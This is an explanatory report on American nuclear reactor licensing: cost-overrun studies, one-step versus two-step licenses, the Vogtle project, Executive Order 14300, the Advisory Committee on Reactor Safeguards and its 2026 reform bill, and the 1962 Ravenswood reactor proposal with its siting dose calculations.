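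Koomey, Hultman and Grubler (2016), in *A reply to “Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors”*, argued that the study hid much of the cost of slow projects by leaving out interest. They also objected that its South Korean figures came from the country's own utility and were not independently audited, and that small early reactors are a poor guide to large modern ones. They agreed that the accident raised costs, partly through regulation, but pointed out that 40 percent of American cancellations came before it. Koomey and Hultman had a stake in the dispute, because the study criticized their earlier work. Their point about interest is still right, and it matters especially for licensing, because a late decision is most expensive when a company has borrowed billions.

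In *Sources of cost overrun in nuclear power plant construction*, Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues (2020) plotted the overnight costs of 107 American reactors and found that costs more than doubled each time the country's total nuclear capacity doubled. Repeating a design did not lower costs. In three of the four standard designs they examined, the first plant was the cheapest.

The team then divided the cost of one common type of plant into 61 accounts and followed each from 1976 to 1987. Indirect costs, such as engineering, supervision and temporary buildings, accounted for 72 percent of the increase. That figure covers more than the cost of regulation. A government cost database that the team used attributed the increase to new safety rules and the rework they caused, but also to too little time between engineering and construction, rigid quality requirements and low morale. In a survey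 of workers at six plants, more than a quarter of unproductive time came from a lack of materials and tools.

The team modeled the containment building to get a closer estimate. Its cost more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, and they attributed roughly 30 percent of the increase to safety staff and procedures interrupting the work. About another 30 percent came from research and development, mainly a new design with thicker steel, which also served safety. Most of the rest came from falling productivity on site. These percentages are a rough guide, because the researchers had to use their judgment to assign changes to causes and because the containment's direct cost was only 3 to 4 percent of a plant's total cost in 1976 and 1987.

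*Analysis of Stakeholder Involvement in Nuclear Power Plant Cost Overruns* (Forsyth, Larsen and colleagues, 2026) uses a newer model to compare a well-run plant of 1987 with a typical one, which cost $1.31 billion more including interest. Rework accounted for 48 percent of the difference and low productivity for 30 percent. The model attributes 36 percent of the rework, or about a sixth of the extra cost, to the regulator. All of that share comes from starting to build before the design was finished, which the model assumes was the regulator's responsibility. One could as easily attribute it to the owners, who used the freedom two-step licensing gave them to start early.

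These studies measure different things, but all put the regulator's direct share between a sixth and a third. None of them compares two approvals with one. Most of the damage they describe came from rules that changed and designs that were unfinished during construction. A second approval makes it easier to start building with an unfinished design, but the NRC can order changes to any reactor, whatever its license.

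### One license instead of two

In 1989 the NRC created another licensing route, Part 52 of its regulations. The main ideas had appeared in a 1978 bill that Congress never passed. The National Academies' *Laying the Foundation for New and Advanced Nuclear Reactors* (2023) describes the route's components.

An early site permit approves a location before a company has chosen a reactor or decided to build one. A design certification approves a standard reactor design by regulation, so that any later applicant can cite it. A combined license then authorizes one company to build and operate one plant. An applicant can use all three, and ideally the NRC then only has to check that the approved design suits the approved site. The NRC does not reopen matters it has settled unless significant new information appears.

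The second decision shrinks to checking whether the company built what it promised, without judging the design again. The combined license lists the checks, called inspections, tests, analyses and acceptance criteria (ITAAC), before construction. For a piping system, the license might require a pressure test and state the result that counts as a pass. Before the company loads fuel, the NRC must find that the plant meets all the criteria. Opponents can ask for a hearing at that stage only if they can show that the plant does not or will not meet one of them.

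This removes much of the danger of a late refusal, but it also fixes the design early. A company that finds a problem during construction may need the NRC's approval to fix it. Lochbaum, whose organization had fought the industry over many licenses, was amused by the irony. Under the old system, a company could reroute pipes on its own authority and defend the result at the end. Under a combined license, the same change could require a formal amendment, which opponents could challenge and for which the NRC charged $272 an hour.

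### Vogtle and V.C. Summer

The first two projects to test the new route were Vogtle in Georgia and V.C. Summer in South Carolina. In early 2012 the NRC issued combined licenses for two reactors at each site, all of a certified Westinghouse design, the AP1000. The owners of V.C. Summer abandoned their reactors in 2017 after spending $9 billion. Vogtle's reactors entered service in 2023 and 2024, about seven years late, and their cost rose from an initial estimate of $14 billion to roughly $35 billion.

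Part 52 worked in the narrow sense that Vogtle, unlike Shoreham, was not blocked once it was built. But the frozen design caused trouble. By Lochbaum's count, Vogtle's owner sent the NRC more than half a dozen requests for amendments in 2013 alone, including one about the foundation. The National Academies blame part of the delay and overspending on major design changes that proved necessary during construction.

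Most of the reported failures had little to do with the form of the license. According to Pielke's summary, a 2024 Department of Energy review found that too little engineering was done before construction, prefabricated sections were late and incomplete, the workforce had no recent experience, and components failed 40 to 80 percent of their tests and needed rework. Eash-Gates and colleagues found that crews at the two sites placed concrete eight to thirteen times more slowly than the industry's cost guidelines assumed. The second Vogtle reactor cost less than the first, so the builders did learn something.

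Two projects with the same design, begun after a thirty-year gap in American construction, cannot prove that one-step licensing is worse. But they show that a company can lose control of a project even with a certified design, a license and no second vote ahead. This fits Ehrlich's 1979 forecast that merging the approvals would save little.

### Why developers have gone back to two steps

TerraPower at Kemmerer, the Tennessee Valley Authority at Clinch River and Kairos Power, for its test reactors in Tennessee, all chose to apply for construction permits, the first step of the older two-step route. That route still suits first-of-a-kind plants, much as it did in the 1950s, because developers can apply before they finish the design. TerraPower had not yet finished designing its sodium-salt heat exchanger, as a combined license would have required.

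The National Academies suggest using both routes in turn. A developer builds its first plant in two steps, corrects the problems that construction reveals, and then submits the improved design for certification, so that later plants can avoid a full review. This also spreads out the cost of applying, which can reach many tens of millions of dollars in NRC fees and many hundreds of millions for tests and analyses. Going straight to a combined license can be difficult. Oklo, a developer of very small reactors, applied for one, and the NRC ended the review after deciding that the company had not adequately answered its questions.

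Developers who return to two-step licensing are betting that what they learn during construction will be worth the risk of a late refusal.

A third set of rules, Part 53, took effect in April 2026. Congress had told the NRC in a 2019 law to write a framework that would suit any type of reactor, because the existing rules assumed that water cools the core. Under Part 53, a company can still license a reactor in two steps, with a construction permit and later an operating license, or in one step, with a combined license. It can also use early site permits, certified designs and a manufacturing license, which allows it to make reactors in a factory and ship them to approved sites.

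A company can get a limited authorization to drive piles and lay foundations before the NRC has finished reviewing the whole plant. It must have a plan to undo the work if the NRC rejects the plant. This partly answers Ehrlich's worry about sunk money, though the company would still lose what it had spent.

The other provision lets applicants for small modular reactors, and for reactors that don't use ordinary water as coolant, calculate the area in which an accident could give people more than 1 rem over four days and make prompt protective action necessary. If that area ends at the plant's fence, the applicant does not have to submit emergency plans from state and local governments. This is sensible if the calculation is sound, since no one outside the fence would need to evacuate. It also prevents those governments from holding up the plant by refusing to take part in emergency planning,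 as New York and Suffolk County did at Shoreham.

### The 18-month deadline

Executive Order 14300 told the NRC to replace its nonbinding schedules with fixed deadlines. The agency gets at most 18 months to decide on an application for a new reactor of any type, and at most a year to decide whether an existing reactor may keep running. Caps on the hourly fees it can collect from applicants are meant to enforce these deadlines. The order also told the NRC to trim the Committee's reviews and streamline hearings.

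The NRC took about 21 months from accepting the Kemmerer application to authorizing the permit, about three months longer than the order allows. The 18-month limit is more demanding than that difference suggests because it covers reactors "of any type," including ones that nobody has built before. In 1979 Ehrlich thought the NRC might reach 12 to 18 months in the most favorable case, with a preapproved design on a preapproved site.

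With two steps, each application has its own review deadline. That gives a developer a reason to leave hard questions for the operating license, and the staff a reason to allow it. Petti, the Committee's vice chair, had already described the burden shifting toward the operating license. Ehrlich saw a related problem in a proposal for time limits on state reviews, because an applicant that faces opponents and a deadline has an incentive to withhold information.

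Supporters have a real case for faster licensing. Ehrlich estimated that, for a large reactor due to open in 1987, each month of delay cost $8.9 million during licensing and $10.6 million during construction. One complaint in the order is that only two of the reactors the NRC has authorized since 1978 have entered commercial operation. That is accurate, but it is weaker evidence against the NRC than it appears, because utilities also dropped reactors for other reasons. Cancellations already outnumbered new orders in 1975 and 1976, as utilities cut their forecasts of demand, and the owners of the V.C. Summer project abandoned it after the NRC had approved it.

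Pielke argues that costs rose because of policy choices, and he wants Congress to bar the NRC from ordering design changes during construction unless it finds a substantial hazard. This would address the causes that the cost studies identified more directly than a deadline for the paperwork would. But it is hard to decide what counts as substantial. Before the accident in March 1979, few people would have counted the confusing control room at Three Mile Island as a substantial hazard.

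Critics of the speed-up worry about its breadth. Senator Patty Murray and Representative Marcy Kaptur are the senior Democrats on the panels that fund the NRC. In a letter of September 18, 2026, they counted 47 regulations, 27 rulemakings and 71 guidance documents under revision because of the order (Senate Appropriations Committee, 2026). They supported efficient licensing but doubted that the NRC had examined the combined effect of so many changes. They asked, among other things, what results would lead the NRC to restore a requirement it had removed.

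Guerra and Khlaaf go further in a report for the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry. They trace much of the pressure to speed up licensing to AI companies that want electricity for data centers sooner than anyone can build reactors. In their view, the speed-up weakens the regulator's independence and pushes it to license novel designs on unrealistic timetables. They have not shown that any recent approval was unsafe, and nobody could yet, because none of the new two-step power reactors has received an operating license. Their concern is strongest for first-of-a-kind designs, where the NRC has the least experience and the first application leaves the most questions open. If reviewers run short of time on those designs, the NRC will have to settle the questions at the second step, when the plant is nearly finished and refusing it costs the most.

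## Why did Congress require an independent expert committee, and how does it work?

NRC staff who find an application weak must now say so under a deadline and a president who wants reactors approved quickly. The AEC's staff faced similar pressure in the 1950s, when the AEC was trying to start a nuclear industry. The Committee gives the regulator a second opinion from people who are not building careers inside the agency. Congress made that opinion compulsory and public in 1957, after the AEC had set one aside and kept it from the public.

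### From two panels to one committee

The AEC set up its first panel of outside safety advisers, the Reactor Safeguard Committee, in June 1947, with the physicist Edward Teller as chairman. The government then owned every reactor in the country. According to the NRC's *ACRS History*, the AEC added a second panel in late 1950, the Industrial Committee on Reactor Location Problems, to study sites. The panels' work overlapped because a reactor's danger depends partly on its location, and in July 1953 the AEC merged them into the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, the name the Committee still has.

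The AEC had created the Committee on its own authority and could have abolished it the same way. No law required the agency to seek, follow or publish the Committee's advice. Few people outside the government had reason to care until private companies began applying to build reactors near cities.

### The 1956 letter on the Fermi reactor

In 1956 the Power Reactor Development Company, a group of companies led by Detroit Edison, asked to build a reactor at Lagoona Beach, Michigan, on the shore of Lake Erie and within about 30 miles of both Detroit and Toledo. It named the plant after the physicist Enrico Fermi. The design was a fast breeder, which uses fast-moving neutrons to turn ordinary uranium into plutonium and can make more fuel than it burns. Like the Kemmerer plant, it used liquid sodium as coolant.

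The fuel in a fast reactor is concentrated in a small core. If it melts and slumps together, the chain reaction can speed up suddenly. TerraPower left this accident out of its analysis for Kemmerer. It was a recent concern in 1956 because part of the core of a small experimental breeder reactor in Idaho had melted during a test the previous November.

The Committee gave the AEC its opinion in a letter in June. According to Walker and Wellock's history of nuclear regulation, the members thought there was not yet enough information to be sure the reactor could run at that site without endangering the public. They also doubted that the company could answer the open questions on its own schedule, and they urged the AEC to do more experiments with breeder reactors. In August the commissioners voted three to one to issue the construction permit anyway, and the AEC refused to make the letter public.

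The AEC had a reasonable argument for granting the permit, because the company still needed an operating license to load fuel. Labor unions led by the United Auto Workers challenged the permit, and their challenge became the 1961 case in which the Supreme Court upheld the AEC's approach. But the permit relied on a forecast that research would answer the questions in time, and the Committee had doubted that forecast. People living around the site could not consider those doubts because they were not allowed to read them.

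Senator Anderson, then chair of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, was furious about the secrecy. The dispute, to which Mazuzan and Walker devote two chapters of *Controlling the Atom*, fits the AEC's wider reluctance to slow the industry down.

The reactor received its operating license in 1963. In October 1966 a loose piece of metal blocked the flow of sodium coolant, and some of the fuel melted. Nobody was hurt, and the surge in power that the Committee had feared did not happen. This showed that fuel could melt in a fast reactor near two large cities after the AEC had judged it ready to run. The accident does not prove that the Committee was right to hesitate in 1956, because the Committee had stressed problems other than a blocked coolant channel.

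### What the 1957 law required

Anderson and his colleagues put their remedy into the insurance law that reactor manufacturers badly wanted. *Public Law 85-256* (1957), which President Eisenhower signed on September 2, established the Committee by statute, so the AEC could no longer dissolve it. The Committee had to review every application to license a power or testing reactor. Its report became part of the application's record and had to be public, except where security classification prevented that. The law also required a public hearing on every such application.

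Congress also gave the Committee a standing duty to advise the AEC on the hazards of existing and proposed reactors and on whether proposed safety standards were adequate. The AEC could assign it other tasks. Recently, for example, the NRC commissioners asked it to investigate a slow chemical reaction that was damaging concrete at the Seabrook plant in New Hampshire. Members visited the site, held a public meeting, and concluded that the owner and the NRC staff were managing the problem adequately.

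The law allows up to 15 members, whom the Commission appoints for four-year terms. It does not expressly bar the Commission from appointing its own staff, but it was written with outsiders in mind, since it pays members by the day and covers their travel. It also relaxed some conflict-of-interest rules, which made it easier to recruit people with jobs elsewhere. The members choose their own chair.

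Congress did not give the Committee a veto. The regulator can issue a permit the day after receiving a letter that recommends against it. As Halnon, the current chair, told the commissioners in June 2026, "We are not a gate that you have to go through." Congress also let the agency that receives the advice keep the power to appoint the Committee's members. Under the 1957 law, the regulator could still ignore the Committee's advice, as it had with the Fermi reactor, but the public would know.

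That remedy directly addresses the abuse, but it does less to prevent a regulator from choosing agreeable members or a committee from softening its letters to stay on good terms with the agency.

### From the first meeting to the letter

The members still work part-time, for a limited number of days each year, with support from a permanent staff of engineers and administrators. Craig Harrington, the Committee's member-at-large, explained the current procedure to the commissioners at the NRC meeting in June 2026.

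Once the NRC staff have accepted an application, the Committee begins work in parallel with them. One member drafts a list of the design's unusual features, and the others challenge it to remove items that are new only to the person who wrote it. The Committee then meets briefly and privately with the staff to check whether both have noticed the same main issues. If the two disagree, Committee members can pursue a point on their own.

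Next, members question the company, mostly in subcommittee meetings that the public can attend. At the first meeting, they expect a thorough description of the plant and its safety case, the argument that it is safe. They send their main questions ahead of time so the company can bring the right engineers. Later meetings cover the three things any reactor must do to be safe: control how much heat it produces, carry that heat away, and hold in its radioactive material. Members spend most of their time on the parts that nobody has reviewed before.

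The number of meetings depends on the design. The Committee needed only one or two for the reactor planned for Clinch River, which uses well-understood technology. The meetings on the Kemmerer reactor took five days, and experts from Argonne National Laboratory had trained the members in liquid-metal reactors beforehand.

Once the staff have finished a safety evaluation with no open items, the Committee questions them about their conclusions. The members then draft the letter together, line by line, until they agree. Petti, the vice chair, compared this to "messy sausage making" but defended it because having to agree on the wording brings out disagreements.

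### A different kind of check

The NRC's staff check an application chapter by chapter against the rules and the agency's guidance. The Committee used to do much the same, usually after the staff had finished, which made its review slow and partly redundant. Douglas Weaver, a commissioner who has worked both on the NRC's staff and in the industry, said that people in both places saw the Committee as a gauntlet to run at the end.

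The Committee now starts from the safety functions and examines how the whole plant performs each one. It then starts from the parts and looks for any new fuel, coolant, material or valve that the safety case depends on. Members check the role of a familiar part, usually without reviewing its technical details, but they study a new part in enough depth to judge whether it can do its job.

Petti gave an example of how the results can differ. A company had operating data from four or five reactors around the world, but their size and conditions did not match its own design in the way NRC guidance calls for. Following the guidance exactly would have meant building a test facility, which Petti estimated would cost a million dollars. The coolant was sodium, and nobody doubts that sodium carries heat well. Petti wanted the staff to ask how much margin the design had and to make the company test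 its computer codes against the data it already had, an answer that a reviewer with a checklist has trouble reaching.

Halnon acknowledged that members who look at the whole plant will probably miss small failures to comply with the rules, so their review can't replace the staff's. The Committee traces radioactive material from the core to wherever an accident might carry it, until the material is no longer a hazard, but it does not examine evacuation plans, the issue that kept Shoreham from opening.

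### How much weight the advice carries

The Committee's best-documented success is in general policy more than in the review of any single reactor. It supported the idea of quantitative safety goals, which state in numbers how much risk a reactor may add to people's lives, and it drafted the first set. According to the NRC, that draft became the basis for the agency's later work on a safety goal policy. The NRC's account of its own adviser is bound to be favorable, but the order of events is clear.

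Individual reviews have changed designs too. Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez cited two in July 2026, according to Daily Energy Insider's *House Subcommittee Advances Six Nuclear Bills to Streamline NRC Licensing* (2026). One concerned corrosion in Hermes 2, a test reactor that Kairos Power plans in Tennessee, and the other concerned a weakness in the emergency cooling of NuScale's small reactor.

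The NuScale case shows what the Committee can add. The reactor's cooling water contains boron, which absorbs neutrons and helps control the chain reaction. In some accidents the water would boil, leave its boron behind, condense and run back to the core. Members pointed out in 2020 that this diluted water might restart the reaction in a reactor that was supposed to be shut down. A reviewer assigned to one chapter could easily overlook this danger, because the cooling system would be working as intended and the problem lay in how it affected control of the reaction. NuScale changed its design so that more boron would mix into the returning water.

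The 1956 letter is the clearest case of the regulator rejecting the Committee's advice. When the staff recently disagreed with the Committee over an untried reactor's design criteria, they kept the option of refusing the company later, so it is not yet clear whose judgment will prevail.

The proposal for a reactor at Ravenswood, in New York City, and the safety questions common to many reactors also tested the Committee's influence. That influence is hard to measure in ordinary reviews. Halnon told the commissioners that much of the value never appears in the Committee's letter, because a company or the staff may fix a problem as soon as a member raises it. Petti recalled telling the developer X-energy that its account of how much radioactive material an accident could release had missed something big, and the company admitted it had not thought about the matter that way. Counting formal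 recommendations would miss most such cases and would also reward recommendations made for show. Halnon remembered a review from his time in the industry in which a subcommittee chair asked him for something to put in the report so that the members would appear to have done their job.

The Committee has tried to develop performance indicators but has not found any it trusts. Halnon said it first asks itself whether it met the schedule. That is easy to check but does not show whether the members found what they should have. He planned to have observers compare several months of meetings with the Committee's own standards in late 2026.

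The evidence on the Committee's independence is also mixed. Members disagree publicly with companies and with the staff, and in June they told the commissioners that some recent applications were thin. But Halnon described the Committee as limited by the law, the executive order and "the expectations of the Commission." The commissioners, who appoint the members, were delighted to hear him speak of "one team" with the staff and of helping the agency meet its schedules.

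Working closely with the staff lets the Committee raise problems early, and a problem raised in month four is much easier to solve than one raised in month seventeen. But some of the exchange has moved out of public view. Where the Committee would once have scheduled a subcommittee meeting to discuss a document, its members may now settle a single question with the staff in an hour's phone call. The public loses nothing if the question was minor, but if it was important, the record may include only the answer and not the doubt that prompted it. Congress passed the 1957 law to put such doubts on the record.

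### The complaint about trade secrets

The 1957 law made an exception for classified information, but in 2026 the members' main complaint about secrecy concerned commercial information. Companies may mark material in an application as proprietary, and the NRC then withholds it from the public. Members can read this material but can't discuss it, because the Committee has to meet in the open.

Petti told the commissioners that one letter was among the hardest the Committee ever wrote because everything was proprietary. Members had to walk up to a screen to read the material, then return to a public meeting where they could not discuss it. The company in the dispute over design criteria had marked all its criteria proprietary. It is hard to see why a whole set of basic safety requirements should be a trade secret.

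Petti thought such cases were isolated and said some companies were completely open. The Committee's guidance now asks applicants to present their safety case with as little proprietary material as they can. Harrington said this was critical for the public to understand why a plant is safe. If a company declines, though, the members can complain in a letter, but part of their reasoning will stay hidden.

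### Doing only what the law demands

The Committee had been trimming its work for several years before the White House intervened, and a House bill, the *ACRS Reform Act* (2023), would have changed its organization and duties. In May 2025, Executive Order 14300 reduced the Committee's functions to the minimum needed to meet its legal obligations, according to the NRC's *Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards*. The NRC takes that minimum to be reviewing new reactors and proposed safety standards. The order also told the Committee to concentrate on issues that are "truly novel and noteworthy," as quoted in the American Nuclear Society's *Energy subcommittee discusses nuclear reform bills, draft legislation*.

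The Committee turned this into a flowchart. For each document, members first ask whether the law requires a review, then look for anything "unique, novel, and noteworthy" (UNN). Every member used to read a document before the Committee decided whether to review it. Now one specialist reads it and makes a recommendation, so the Committee can dismiss five or six documents at a single meeting. It has also reduced its subcommittees from nine or ten to three, and it holds fewer meetings and writes fewer letters.

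Halnon warned the commissioners not to read too much into the falling numbers, because several large reviews had recently ended. But he said that before the order, the Committee had looked at some matters it would probably skip today.

Much of this is sensible. When a company wants to build the tenth copy of a reactor, the members have little to add about the parts that have not changed, which are most of the design. They can look at what has changed and whether the new site falls within the conditions the design assumes. But novelty is an imperfect guide to danger. The reactor that melted at Three Mile Island was of a common type. David Wright, a commissioner, asked whether the screen was at odds with reviewing the whole safety case, and Harrington conceded that it could be. He said that a part the Committee had seen before might count as novel if a company used it in a new way, and that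 the members would not treat a part as settled forever because they had once looked at it. Starting from the safety functions gives them another chance to catch problems the screen misses.

The NRC announced on November 12, 2026, that it would write the Committee's narrower role into its regulations. According to Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026), the rule directs the Committee toward first-of-a-kind designs, emerging safety issues and other matters where its expertise is most useful. Nieh, who chairs the NRC, and Halnon both praised the rule. The agency used a direct final rule, a faster process for changes it expects to draw no serious opposition. Unless it receives significant objections, the rule takes effect 75 days after publication, in late January 2027 at the earliest.

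A 1957 statute requires the Committee to report on every new power reactor, however familiar its design. A regulation can't override a statute, so only Congress can remove that duty. In 2026 the House voted to loosen it.

### The bill that began as a muzzle

Representative Diana Harshbarger, a Republican from Tennessee, introduced H.R. 9613 on July 9, 2026. She argues in *Support the Nuclear Advisory Committee Reform Act* that the Committee was essential when reactors were largely untested and the regulator had little expertise of its own, but that the NRC has since acquired plenty and a 1957 law does not suit the coming wave of advanced reactors. Her office presented ending mandatory review of every application as a main purpose of the bill in its announcement, *Harshbarger Introduces Bill to Refocus Nuclear Safety Reviews on Advanced Reactors* (2026).

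Under the July text of the *Nuclear Advisory Committee Reform Act* (2026), the Committee would have reviewed an application only "if the Commission specifically requests" it. Members could have proposed a review but not started one. The same limit would have applied to their advice on hazards and safety standards. The Commission, instead of the members, would have chosen the chair, and most members could have served no more than two terms.

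The July draft still required the Committee to publish any report it wrote. That would have been little help in a case like the Fermi reactor's, because an agency that expected an unfavorable letter could have chosen not to ask for one.

Democrats on the House Energy and Commerce Committee objected to this part. Frank Pallone, the panel's most senior Democrat, said in June that the draft "sharply limits" the Advisory Committee's role. At a subcommittee session on July 14, Kathy Castor of Florida supported a narrower focus but said she could not back a proposal that would "silence" the Advisory Committee's members. She wanted them to keep the right to raise problems on their own initiative. Harshbarger promised to work with the Democrats, and the subcommittee approved the bill by voice vote.

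Trump v. Slaughter, a Supreme Court decision that allows the president to remove the heads of independent agencies, had sharpened the dispute. An NRC commissioner who can be fired has more reason to avoid a letter that might embarrass the administration. Pallone warned that Democratic support for nuclear bills would "evaporate" if the president fired or threatened another commissioner, according to Daily Energy Insider.

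Harshbarger is partly right about expertise. The NRC knows far more than the AEC did in 1957, and the Committee should not repeat the agency's work. But the NRC is losing some of that expertise. Robert Menendez of New Jersey said more than 400 career staff had left since January 2025, with safety teams among the worst hit. Harshbarger also does not address why Congress acted in 1957. The AEC had expert advice on the Fermi reactor, but disregarded it and kept it private. A better-qualified staff would not have prevented that.

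In September the full House panel adopted a replacement text and approved the bill along with five others on nuclear power (ExchangeMonitor, *Six nuclear bills advance out of the House Energy and Commerce*, 2026). Pallone said the new text removed the provision that let the Committee act only when the NRC asked, and that he would now support it. The House passed the bill in the week of November 9 (Keith, *House Passes Four Nuclear Bills, Advances Fuel Measures*, 2026).

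The House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *Chairman Guthrie Applauds House Passage of Six Bills* summarizes the text that passed, and Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Finds Its Fast Lane for Nuclear Legislation* (2026) gives a similar account. The main differences are these:

| | Law since 1957 | July 2026 draft | Text the House passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applications for new reactors | The Committee must review each one | The Committee reviews one only if the Commission asks | The Committee may decline those that do not merit its attention |
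| Hazards and safety standards | The Committee advises without waiting for a request | The Committee advises only if the Commission asks | The Committee no longer needs a request |
| Where to focus | No instruction | Reactor design, and issues that are safety-significant, novel and not already dealt with | Nearly the same, but an issue may be "noteworthy or novel" |

The revised text is a large improvement on the July draft because it lets the advisers, rather than the regulator, decide what to review. It would also let members skip routine applications and spend the time on unusual ones, which they can't do now. But part-time members who are appointed by the Commission, and who judge their work partly by whether it stays on schedule, may decline a review that the public would have wanted. Under present law, nobody has to rely on their judgment about what to review, because the committee's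 letter is compulsory.

The House vote does not change the law, because the Senate would also have to pass the bill. The House panel did not mention a Senate companion bill or any senator's position in its announcement, so the bill's prospects are unclear. If the Senate does not pass it before this Congress ends in early January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

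## What happened when a reactor was proposed for the middle of New York City?

On December 10, 1962, Consolidated Edison, New York City's electric company, asked the AEC for a permit to build the largest nuclear plant in the world. The site was Ravenswood, on the Queens bank of the East River, about a mile and a half from both Central Park and the United Nations. According to *Containing the Atom* (Walker, 1992), five million people lived or worked within five miles of the site by day, and three million at night. The AEC's staff and the Committee had to judge whether engineered safeguards could make up for putting a reactor so close to so many people.

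### Why the company wanted a city site

Ravenswood would generate 1,000 megawatts of electricity. The encyclopedia article *Ravenswood Nuclear Power Plant* puts the reactor's share at 750 megawatts, with the rest coming from oil burned to heat the steam further. Con Edison's new plant at Indian Point, 24 miles from the city, generated 275 megawatts, also partly from oil.

Con Edison wanted the reactor in the city mainly to avoid the cost of transmitting electricity from farther away. It had to bury many of its lines in the city, at about $3 million a mile. The New York Times' *Con Ed's vision of a nuclear future* reports that the company estimated a reactor of this size at Indian Point would need $75 million of extra transmission lines, on top of the $175 million for the reactor. A nuclear plant would also spare Queens the smoke of another oil-burning plant, and coal miners' strikes could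 not interrupt its fuel supply.

The number of people living near a reactor matters because a utility can hope to evacuate 500 people but not five million. Harland Forbes, the company's chairman, thought the number was irrelevant. "Either these plants are safe to build or they're not," he said, whether an accident would affect 500 people or five million.

### The rules for choosing a site

The AEC had adopted its first site criteria that spring, as Part 100 of its regulations. The staff's first draft, in 1959, had stressed distance over safeguards, and both the industry and the Committee objected. In a September 1960 letter, *Evaluation of Reactor Sites*, the Committee declined to recommend that the AEC adopt a draft as a regulation. Companies feared that the numbers in the proposal's sample calculation would become requirements, so the AEC moved the calculation into a separate technical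 document and called the criteria an interim guide.

Under the Atomic Energy Commission's *Reactor Site Criteria* (1962), an applicant had to imagine a major accident, usually one that melted much of the core, and work out three distances:

- The exclusion area is land the company controls, normally with no residents. It must be large enough that someone standing at its edge for the first two hours would receive no more than 25 rem to the whole body or 300 rem to the thyroid. The rem is a unit of radiation dose, and the thyroid matters because it collects the iodine that a damaged reactor releases.
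- The low population zone surrounds the exclusion area and holds few enough people that officials could evacuate or shelter them. Someone at its outer edge must stay within the same limits for as long as the radioactive cloud takes to pass.
- The population center distance runs from the reactor to the nearest densely populated place with more than about 25,000 residents. It must be at least one and a third times the distance to the outer edge of the low population zone, and longer near a very large city.

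The AEC stressed that these doses were reference values for comparing sites and that it did not consider them acceptable for the public. The dose limits did not account for the large total dose that a million people could receive from small individual doses, or for an accident worse than the one assumed reaching a city too large to evacuate. The third distance protected against both.

### Working out the distances

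The separate document was *Calculation of Distance Factors for Power and Test Reactor Sites* (DiNunno, Anderson and colleagues, 1962), usually known by its number, TID-14844. The AEC team began with the iodine in the core. A reactor that has run for a long time holds about 25,000 curies of iodine-131, the most important form, for each megawatt of heat. The team assumed that half of it escapes into the containment and that half of that sticks to surfaces. They also assumed that the containment stays intact but leaks 0.1 percent of its contents a day. Because iodine-131 loses half its radioactivity every eight days, most of it decays before it can leak, and about 72 curies per megawatt get out.

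The team then assumed that a light wind of one meter per second carries the cloud steadily in one direction through still, stable air. The cloud spreads as it goes, so the amount a person breathes in falls with distance raised to the power 1.5. Adding up the different forms of iodine gives a simple formula for the thyroid dose over the whole accident:

dose in rem ≈ 19.4 × P ÷ d^1.5

Here P is the reactor's power in megawatts of heat and d is the distance in kilometers. Setting the dose to 300 rem and solving for d gives the distance to the edge of the low population zone. For a 1,500-megawatt reactor, the largest in the published table, that distance is about 21 kilometers, or 13 miles. The distance is proportional to P^(2/3), so doubling a reactor's power increases the distance by about 60 percent.

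Ravenswood's reactor would have produced roughly 2,000 megawatts of heat, which puts the edge of the zone about 16 miles away. For the two-hour dose at the exclusion boundary, 0.355 replaces 19.4 in the formula, and the answer is about 1.1 miles. Walker gives nearly the same distances for a reactor of Ravenswood's rating:

| | Calculated distance | Ravenswood |
|---|---|---|
| Exclusion area | 1 mile | A plot of 675 by 550 feet |
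| Low population zone | 16.5 miles | 28,000 people within half a mile by day |
| Population center | 21.5 miles | Already inside one |

The plot's edge would have been only about 100 meters from a reactor at its center. The same equations give a thyroid dose there of about 22,000 rem in two hours, some 75 times the limit. Nobody could have evacuated the surrounding neighborhoods quickly, so the low population zone would have had to end at the fence as well. The thyroid dose there over the whole accident comes to about 1.2 million rem, 4,000 times the limit. The equations are crude so close to a large building, but they show how heavily Con Edison was relying on its safeguards.

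Even so, the rules did not exclude the site. The AEC wrote that its guides reflected a policy of keeping reactors away from dense populations, but that applicants were "free and indeed encouraged" to argue for other considerations. This was reasonable because the calculated dose is proportional to the leak, so a containment that leaks a hundredth as much gives a hundredth of the dose. DiNunno and colleagues had also left out the effect of water sprays and filters, which they thought could cut the iodine by a factor of 10 to 1,000, and they listed several other assumptions that probably overstated the dose. But they warned that if the containment failed at the start of the accident, the consequences would grow by "many orders of magnitude."

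### The opposition

Con Edison applied during a newspaper strike, but the news still spread. On February 19, 1963, in sleet and snow, 250 to 300 people filled a church auditorium near the site. They listened politely to the company until Robert Beardsly, a biology professor, told them that no dose of radiation was known to be safe. Mario Cariello, the Queens borough president, then said he opposed the plant, to loud applause. Residents formed a committee against it, led by Irving Katz, a biochemist who lived nearby.

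In April Forbes told Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy that some concerns were "rather silly" and that the public had come to accept nuclear plants as a matter of course. The next day David Lilienthal, the AEC's first chairman, told the committee that he "would not dream of living in the Borough of Queens" with a large reactor there. He doubted that safety equipment had improved enough since his time to replace isolation. Senator John Pastore called him unfair, and Representative Chet Holifield suggested that oil interests had influenced him, but neither charge addressed his doubts about the equipment.

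In June the City Council held a hearing on a bill to ban commercial reactors from the city. Fifty-nine witnesses spoke for more than seven hours and split almost evenly. Glenn Seaborg, who now chaired the AEC, sent a statement doubting that a city could legally pass such a law, because Congress had given the federal government sole authority over reactor safety. The AEC also sent a lawyer, who could not discuss the merits of an application still before the agency. *Nucleonics Week*, a trade journal that favored nuclear power, complained that the lawyer had to avoid the technical questions and that Con Edison's answers were worse.

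Seaborg was less careful in a speech that November, when he said, "I would live next door to the atom." He was answering Lilienthal and did not name Ravenswood, but Lilienthal accused him of prejudging the application. By then, AEC staff were privately telling the company that the site would probably be rejected.

### What the staff and the Committee found

Con Edison based its case on a double containment. It planned a concrete dome 150 feet across and seven feet thick, with two steel shells two feet apart inside it. Porous concrete would fill the gap between the shells, and pumps would keep the air there below normal pressure. The pumps would also push anything that leaked through the inner shell back inside. The company said the structure would hold even if the whole core melted, an accident that nuclear experts did not consider credible.

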